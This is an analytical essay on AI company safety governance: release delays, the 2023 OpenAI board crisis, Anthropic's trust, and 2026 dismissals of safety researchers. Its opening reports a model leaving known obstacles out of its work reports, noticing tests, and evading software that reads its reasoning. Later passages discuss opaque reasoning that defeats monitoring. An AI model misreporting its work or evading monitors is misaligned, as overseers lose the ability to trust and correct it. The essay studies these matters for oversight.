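According to the OpenAI safety report quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at avoiding detection by software that reads its written reasoning. Thezvi argues that alignment tests become more misleading as models improve, so a similar score may mean a worse model.

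This is uncomfortable because OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over how the model reported its work. Leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than claiming to have done work that wasn't done, and GPT-6.2 may have been much more honest than GPT-6.1. But unless OpenAI publishes both models' results on the same test, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the fault or became more willing to accept it. OpenAI did tell the public about the weakness, whereas it gave no such warning before the GPT-4o update.

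The decision on GPT-6.2 also matters for judging how much power the safety staff have. Seven weeks is long enough for developers to repair a model or for public attention to move on. Safety staff have real influence if they can delay a model until it is repaired, but much less if they can delay it only until attention fades.

### Anthropic's limited release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of companies and organisations instead of making it generally available. Its tests had shown that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, including flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The selected group was meant to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required it to limit the release.

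No public account describes a disagreement inside Anthropic about the decision or names the employees who proposed it. A limited release can suit the sales staff as well as the safety staff. Anthropic gave up income from ordinary customers, but it gained experience with the model, goodwill from large companies and a lot of publicity. Safety staff can probably win a limited release much more easily than a cancellation, because the company can reduce the danger without giving up the product.

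Restricting a model to approved customers helps when the main worry is that a stranger will misuse it. This helps much less when the model might act without permission, because trusted customers can also give the model access to sensitive systems. OpenAI's complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's own behavior, and limiting access to approved companies would not have made the model more honest.

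Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026) reported the company's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. In its post at the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and simulated computer systems in which a model practises) for several weeks and halted cyber tests by outside organisations. Anthropic may already have stopped some of its own training when it suggested that it didn't need to, depending on when the pause began.

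This pause followed the incidents in Claude's security tests. Anthropic was no longer bound by a promise to pause, because it had dropped that pledge in February. The pause covered only the environments the company considered riskiest, and other work continued. As at OpenAI, we don't know whether safety staff demanded the pause or executives ordered it.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists the conditions in each case. "Senior support" means a known executive or senior safety leader backed a review, a delay or a limit on the release.

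| Case | Evidence of danger | Threshold set in advance | Senior support | Recent incident | Cost of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | None before the test | Review required | None known | No | Low | Test ran without review |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | None known | Review required | Murati | No | Possibly a conference launch | Review, then release |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Incomplete tests | Yes | None known | No | Losing a head start on Google | Release on schedule |
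| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' unease | No | None known | No | Very low | Release, then withdrawal |
| OpenAI training, August 2026 | An attack and tests of Astra | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Weeks of some training | Pause, then release of Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Measured faults | None cited | Jain | Yes | Reduced by other models | No release |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Measured abilities | None required it | Unclear | None cited | Some lost sales | Limited release |
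| Anthropic training, summer 2026 | Incidents during tests | None cited | Unclear | Yes | Weeks of some training | Partial pause |

The most useful comparison is between the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases, people at OpenAI disliked how a model behaved, and the company cited no threshold that obliged it to stop. The GPT-4o testers in 2025 had an impression, while Jain's colleagues in 2026 had test results. This fits the view that staff gain influence by producing evidence that others can check. But the test results don't explain the whole difference, because the GPT-6.1 decision also came after months of incidents, and the GPT-4o update would have been even easier to delay.

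So the harm a delay would do to the company can't alone explain whether safety staff stopped a release. OpenAI released the update even though waiting would have done it almost no harm, probably because nobody who could stop it saw much to worry about. People agree to a delay more easily when it does little harm, but somebody still has to argue for it. Murati insisted on a review for GPT-4 Turbo, which shows how much a senior person can do even without evidence of a fault.

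Thresholds played a limited role in stopping releases. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, without citing a threshold that required it. GPT-4o had to meet a set standard, but staff had little time to find out whether it did. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI still released it with more safeguards, which is largely how the framework is meant to work. A threshold can be very useful to a safety researcher who wants stronger safeguards, but less so to one who thinks a model should not be released at all.

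Incidents seem more powerful, since all three decisions in the table that followed one involved a pause or a hold. But there are only eight cases, and most of the conditions that could have helped safety staff arrived together in 2026. By then, companies had better tests, more dangerous models, stricter rules and far more public attention than in 2024. We can't separate the effect of an incident from the effects of other changes. Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Anthropic limited its release months before the Hugging Face attack.

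The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies have good reason to announce a delay that makes them look responsible, while the public usually hears about a rushed launch from an unhappy employee or a court case. If a tester quietly persuades a manager to wait two weeks, or tries and gives up, the public doesn't hear about it. Safety staff could therefore be winning or losing many more small arguments than the table shows.

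No AI company has publicly held back a model for several months because its safety staff objected, when it had no recent disaster to explain and nothing comparable to sell instead. That would be the most expensive kind of delay. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, GPT-6.1 Astra had substitutes, and Mythos Preview still reached selected customers. When safety concerns arose about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered its most important advance, the company slowed down, added protections and released it within a month of its first announcement. That may have been the right decision, given how well the model did in the new test of staying within bounds.

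## Whether boards act on safety concerns

OpenAI's directors can overrule its executives on a release, but nobody has publicly credited them with any of the recent delays. A board needs four things to act on a safety warning. The warning has to reach directors without passing through the executives it concerns, who could soften it or leave it out. Directors need time to check it and enough expertise to tell a serious fault from a minor one. Their decision then has to hold when executives, staff and investors resist it. If a board has a 70% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it will successfully act on only about 24% of the warnings it should.

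In 2023 OpenAI's board seemed better placed than most to act on safety concerns. It belonged to a non-profit organisation that controlled the business, and it could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders to keep the directors informed. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within a week. The fullest accounts come from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026.

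### What the directors were not told

Shivon Zilis was a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. She is not a neutral witness. She works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, and OpenAI's lawyers portrayed her as an ally who kept helping him from inside OpenAI, according to California Insider's *Musk companion former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial*. She denied that passing him information was part of her job as a director. Helen Toner, another director at the time, has also said that the board had no warning and learned of the launch from Twitter.

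OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a modest preview of technology it already sold, and few people there expected it to become so popular. Executives may have considered it too minor to mention to the board, which is a good reason not to leave that choice to them. Requiring executives to tell directors about every public release beforehand would occasionally waste the directors' time, but it wouldn't depend on anyone's guess about which products will matter.

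The directors also had trouble finding out about safety reviews. They learned of Microsoft's unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India only afterwards. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the board therefore couldn't tell how well they were working. Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner, in her testimony, compared making AI models to alchemy and said the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The directors would therefore have learned fairly little even from an honest report that a model had passed its review.

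McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board can't accept a chief executive's false claim that a model needs no safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. That seems right, because directors who catch one false claim can no longer assume that other models were reviewed. The lawyers had asked him to assume that GPT-4 Turbo was released without review, but Mira Murati testified that she had sent it for review.

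### Sutskever's evidence

Ilya Sutskever was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, so he could see things the other directors couldn't. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it impossible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman.

Three directors then left during 2023 for unrelated reasons, which cut the board from nine members to six and the votes needed to remove Altman from five to four. Four directors eventually voted to dismiss him, which would not have been enough at the start of the year.

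The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his complaints, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he took about a year to collect the evidence. In the deposition, though, the year refers to how long he had been thinking about Altman's removal, so collecting the evidence may have taken less time.

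Sutskever sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, as a disappearing email. He said that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

The secrecy made it hard to check the evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One accusation concerned Jason Kwon's advice on GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through its review. The memo named several people the directors might talk to, but he didn't know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

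A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters that so much of the evidence came from one person. Suppose directors start with a 10% suspicion that their chief executive is dishonest, then hear of ten incidents, each twice as likely if he is dishonest. If the incidents are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the directors can be 99% sure. But suppose all ten come through one colleague, and there is a 5% chance that she would give the same account of an honest man, because she had misunderstood him or noticed only his worst moments. Her evidence can then multiply the odds by at most 20, so the directors can't be more than 69% sure. Hearing an eleventh incident from her would barely change that, so they could learn much more by talking to another witness.

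Screenshots are better evidence than recollections, and the directors also had their own experience of Altman. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had "materially advanced" worries the board already had, in the words of The Verge (2026). But if the directors questioned witnesses openly, Altman might stop the inquiry, and otherwise they would have to act on evidence they hadn't tested. Internal auditors of the kind Jonas Schuett proposes could have asked Kwon about the review as part of their ordinary work, without revealing that anyone was thinking of dismissing Altman.

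### Five days in November

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed their decision to fire Altman on 16 November 2023. The next day the board announced the firing and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. But around 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman, according to Transformer. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Greg Brockman and other employees for a new subsidiary. Staff who threatened to leave could therefore expect to carry on with much the same work there.

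Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had feared employees would leave en masse and that he had helped Altman return, according to The American Bazaar. McCauley had the impression that Nadella wanted the old leadership back, but he denied demanding it, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reported that Nadella said after the firing that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would want a bigger role in OpenAI's governance.

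The directors might have won Nadella over, or at least kept him neutral, by explaining why they fired Altman. Nadella agreed in court that a lack of candour would be grounds for firing a chief executive. But he said the directors never gave him a specific answer whenever he asked why they had fired Altman, and he called the affair "amateur city", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. The directors may have been protecting the people who had given them evidence, but in doing so they may have lost the support they needed to make the decision last.

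Even Murati, the board's main source, wanted Altman to stay, although many of the screenshots were hers and she became interim chief executive. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". This was a serious objection on safety as well as commercial grounds, because if the company had collapsed, its researchers would probably have gone on building the same models for Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to put OpenAI's mission first.

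Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the staff letter because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. So a signature didn't necessarily mean confidence in Altman. Many employees also stood to lose money because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Once most of the company had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out.

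Sutskever recalled a meeting where executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. In principle, a non-profit set up to benefit humanity should be willing to close a business that endangers people. But employees who faced losing their jobs were unlikely to be persuaded by this, and closing OpenAI would have done little good if its staff had moved to Microsoft.

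That same weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles, but they probably made the directors seem less impartial. Sutskever had already found it strange that Toner published an article praising Anthropic that autumn, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board.

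Sutskever then changed sides and, to save the company, signed the letter calling for Altman's return, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever, the Superalignment team's sponsor, lost his influence. He later blamed a rushed process, inexperienced directors and poor legal advice. Altman called the episode an "incredible betrayal" (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

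### Candour and safety

The directors dismissed Altman over what Toner described as a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, not over a dangerous model or any other single cause. The dispute was about both candour and safety, which are hard to separate because directors who can't trust the chief executive can't rely on his safety reports. Employees, however, were asked to risk their company without seeing a failed safety test or much evidence of dishonesty. They might have reacted differently to a test result they could check for themselves, but we can't infer that from this case, because nobody showed them one.

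Two later inquiries left most of the argument unsettled. For one, the new board hired a law firm, and in March 2024 it restored Altman to the board after the investigators found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Without one, an inquiry could miss concerns that staff are afraid to raise openly, as can a board that hears only from executives.

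In the 2026 trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his suit too late, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The court therefore didn't decide whether Altman had misled his directors.

Sutskever runs a company that competes with OpenAI, which might make him want to damage it. But he also told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a great deal if his testimony hurt the company. His criticisms of Altman and of the board he had sat on therefore deserve somewhat more weight.

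### OpenAI's safety committee

Campbell testified that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has since provided some of that experience. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has studied how to break AI models' safeguards, so he should be able to read a test report critically. In 2025 its other members were D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Nakasone knows far more about cyberattacks than most directors do.

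The committee's record is much harder to judge than its membership. In 2025, Kolter wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever asked OpenAI to delay a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Its role in the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is also unclear.

A safety committee that never halts a release could still be quite effective, because executives who expect it to object may fix a model before sending it for review. But a committee that approved every model regardless of safety would look the same to the public and to most employees, who have to decide whether appealing to it is worth the risk. The committee could help them decide, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many models it reviewed each year, how often it asked for changes, and how often it got them.

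In October 2026, three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and two of OpenAI's advisory groups. They explained in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had chosen these recipients because of their responsibility for overseeing safety. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep models monitorable. By their account, he had discussed this work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it.

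If that is accurate, a member of OpenAI's safety staff could talk to directors before anything had gone wrong, which Sutskever's colleagues in 2023 might have wanted to be able to do. OpenAI dismissed Balesni despite this contact, though it gave his handling of sensitive information as the reason, and he may have overestimated how much support he had. The three also complained of rumours about a "board-level memo" that nobody had raised with them.

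OpenAI publicly denied dismissing people for raising concerns, but it isn't clear what the committee thought of the complaint or whether it investigated. The committee's strongest power, halting a release, may not have helped much anyway, because the researchers were complaining about dismissals and unclear rules on working with outsiders, and neither problem is tied to a particular model.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

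Anthropic tried to make its board less dependent on investors by letting people with no financial stake in the company choose some of the directors. Under the arrangement it described in 2023, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

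The trustees' power works more slowly than the SSC's, because they can't stop a release themselves. They can choose directors who might stop one, and replace directors who never do, so their influence depends heavily on whom they pick. They chose Jay Kreps, who co-founded the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, in 2025. Both have run large companies and would be less likely than OpenAI's 2023 directors to mishandle a dismissal. Neither was known for work on AI safety, so they would need good technical advice from someone other than the executives they oversee.

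A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had a reasonable case for this, since the arrangement was untested and the trustees might use their powers badly. But it means the trustees can resist a few impatient investors more easily than they can resist nearly all of them, who might unite if the trustees blocked a very profitable model.

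So far the trust hasn't had a public dispute with Anthropic. It was in place when the company dropped its pledge to pause, and it isn't clear whether any trustee objected. There is little public evidence that safety staff have taken a concern to Anthropic's directors, although company policy gives staff a way to report suspected breaches. Jacob Coxon made his objections public when he resigned in 2026.

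### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate more independence. According to a 2021 report in The Wall Street Journal, one idea was a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. The founders thought a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

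DeepMind had little leverage over Google, which owned it, paid for most of its research and supplied its compute. Its founders could have left, but they would have needed another backer with enough chips, and that backer would have wanted some control too. They had also sold the company before settling how independent it would be. OpenAI's committee got its powers in a better way, because the attorneys general demanded them while OpenAI still needed something from them.

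The failure still affects DeepMind's safety staff. An unhappy researcher can take a complaint as high as Google's chief executive, but the directors above him oversee a huge advertising and cloud business, and AI safety is one of their many concerns. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter objecting to military use of the company's technology, Time reported. They addressed it to the laboratory's leaders and asked, among other things, for a new governance body to prevent such use. Their complaint wasn't about catastrophic risk, but they would have had less reason to ask for a new body if they already had a good way to reach an independent board.

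### Power without the support of staff and investors

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. The dismissal failed for two reasons that a better-written charter wouldn't have changed: the company was worth very little without its employees, who were free to leave, and its largest investor was ready to hire them.

The board's formal power still had some effect. Altman's firing was reversed only after nearly the whole staff revolted, and he didn't regain his board seat for four months. If only a third of employees had signed the letter, the directors might well have prevailed.

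A board may also find it much easier to delay a model than to remove a popular chief executive. Few people would quit over a three-week delay, and an investor who expects to own shares for years loses little from it. The SSC therefore has a good chance of enforcing a modest decision, provided it hears about the problem in time. A long delay to OpenAI's most valuable product would be closer to the 2023 case, because employees and shareholders could lose substantial sums.

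Directors can improve their chances by winning support from investors and employees. They could agree with major investors in advance on which test results would justify a delay, and show employees the evidence when they order one. OpenAI's directors in 2026 might find staff more receptive than their predecessors did, since hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the letter about pacing AI. But those employees asked for a way to slow the whole industry, and some might still side with their chief executive if the board held back only their company.

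## What happens to staff who speak to outsiders

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. Between them, they had raised concerns with executives, talked to a director and worked with outside experts, all of which they say was part of their jobs. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information but hasn't told the public what the information was.

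### Work that depended on outsiders

Much of the three researchers' work concerned monitorability. OpenAI's reasoning models, introduced in late 2024, write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this chain of thought, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation in Hindustan Times. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

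A model that does more of its reasoning internally may be more capable but harder to supervise. No company wants to give up such a design while its rivals adopt it, so Balesni wanted the companies to agree on limits. To work on that, he had to talk to people outside OpenAI.

One of those people was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who drafted a proposal in the summer of 2026 for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

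Korbak had studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records of what the agents had done. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

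Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025, where she helped lead its work on safety cases. The three researchers credit her with the term "pacing", which the July letter from AI company staff made popular.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he said he too was worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak.

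OpenAI had good reason to worry about security. Its model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that the authorities had recently arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging a sensitive meeting room at the company.

OpenAI's security staff called in several people, including Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the chats had disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

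Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source and point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

The table compares what the researchers say OpenAI told them with what the company has said since.

| Researcher | Conduct in question | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | OpenAI's public position |
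|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Messages to METR and Greenblatt, some on Signal | He dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Signal wasn't approved, but wasn't the only reason |
| Balesni | Talks with outsiders about limits on opaque designs | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | The same |
| Wang | Opening an email meant for an executive | She repeatedly accessed the executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem |

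Wang's case differs from the others because the conduct she describes didn't involve an outsider. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. She says the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and that she opened a sensitive one by mistake and reported it within minutes.

Korbak says he was told the reason for his firing only in conversation. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

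### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated a leak, found disappearing messages and gave the handling of information as its reason for the dismissals. They also agree that Korbak used Signal and that Wang opened the email. In their open letter of 8 October, the three researchers recommended that OpenAI admit outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. A research leader replied in a staff memo that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

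Korbak and Balesni disagree with OpenAI about whether the contacts were authorised. Korbak says OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while he worked on it, and Balesni says he checked with his managers throughout. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a clear rule against unapproved apps and still leave staff unsure what they may tell an outside investigator.

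ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denies this.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. In a statement that Financial Express printed on 9 October, it said it had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but didn't describe it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and didn't link the dismissals to METR. That account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says the company told him.

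The strongest public evidence for OpenAI's account is that it had tolerated a lot of criticism before. Korbak had written on Twitter that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Hundreds of their colleagues signed the letter on pacing AI, and OpenAI isn't known to have dismissed anyone for signing. Disappearing messages also put the company in a difficult position, because it couldn't check what its employees had told an outsider it suspected. Korbak replies that such messages are a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. The deleted messages may also have contained evidence that would have cleared him.

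OpenAI removed three of its most outspoken safety researchers at the same hour and gave them nothing in writing. By the researchers' accounts, the reasons for their removal differed. They had just been arguing with the company about how much outsiders should see. If the breach was as serious as OpenAI says, the company could have told the three privately what it was, even if it had good legal reasons not to tell the public.

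Another possibility lies between the two. Safety staff who work with outside experts have more chances to break confidentiality rules than almost anyone else at a company, so a leak inquiry will tend to reach them first, even if nobody running it minds their opinions. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the explanation was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

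In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three researchers complained that the agreements fell well short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised. Balesni added that in his last week at OpenAI, he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

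On the day of that announcement, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the testing that led to it (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Although the dismissals are a separate matter, the case could bring out evidence about how OpenAI treated people who pressed for more scrutiny, because Korbak and Balesni both worked on the investigation of the attack.

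### Earlier dismissals

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 began with a dispute over what she could publish. She co-led the company's team on the ethics of AI and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied that she would stay only if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected, and that otherwise she would agree a date to leave. She also criticised the company in an email to a group of colleagues.

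Google said it was accepting Gebru's resignation immediately, and that parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and that she had given reviewers too little time. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, but she didn't return.

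OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only sent a brainstorming document to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier sent directors a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against foreign spies, and that the company told him the memo was one reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

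Aschenbrenner's case is the most similar to Korbak's and Balesni's, because in each the company objected to contact with outside researchers and the employee said such contact was normal. But Aschenbrenner could say exactly what OpenAI had accused him of, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse. If so, OpenAI had a reason to say less in 2026, whether or not its objections were justified.

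The motive for a firing can be hard to establish even when there was no leak. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that her former colleagues know this.

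These cases show that an employee can lose her job after raising a concern without anyone outside the company being able to find out why. We shouldn't infer too much from the number of cases, since they became public because someone objected, and companies also dismiss people who really have leaked secrets.

### Shares in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI also required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI pays staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. The agreement forbade signers to mention that it existed. Since OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly, staff could turn their equity into cash only in sales that the company arranged, and it could exclude people from those sales.

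Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. His refusal became public, and the news site Vox reported the terms in May. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and had Altman's signature on them. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

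The agreements must have been most effective against people who had worked at OpenAI longest, since they usually had the most equity and knew the most. No one can say how much criticism the agreements prevented, because anyone who signed couldn't explain why they were quiet.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, they argued, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to do four things:

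- Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using people's equity to punish it.
- Set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risks to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let staff raise such concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

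Companies can easily accept the request about equity, because it would remove no protection they need. The last request is much harder to accept, because a company would have to let employees judge when its own procedures had failed, and a wrong judgement could give a competitor information that the company can't take back. But without that last resort, a company could ignore every concern that staff raised through the proper channels. A panel of outsiders bound to secrecy could decide whether the channels had failed, which would be safer for the company than leaving the decision to each employee.

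If OpenAI had accepted the two requests about independent organisations, Korbak and Balesni might have had a written rule to rely on. They would still have had to show that their messages contained no trade secrets.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 specifically protects AI safety staff, meaning employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of the most serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself, and it may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection.

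The law also lets them report only to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel that gives the person who made a report monthly updates on what the company is doing about it.

A covered employee who sues over a dismissal first has to show that her report contributed to it. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can prove retaliation. It could help the three researchers, who also raised concerns inside OpenAI, but they would have to persuade a court that those concerns were about a danger or violation the law covers.

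SB 53 leaves out many people who might notice a danger, such as contractors and engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An older California law protects employees generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or within their company, but it is less useful for reporting dangers that are legal.

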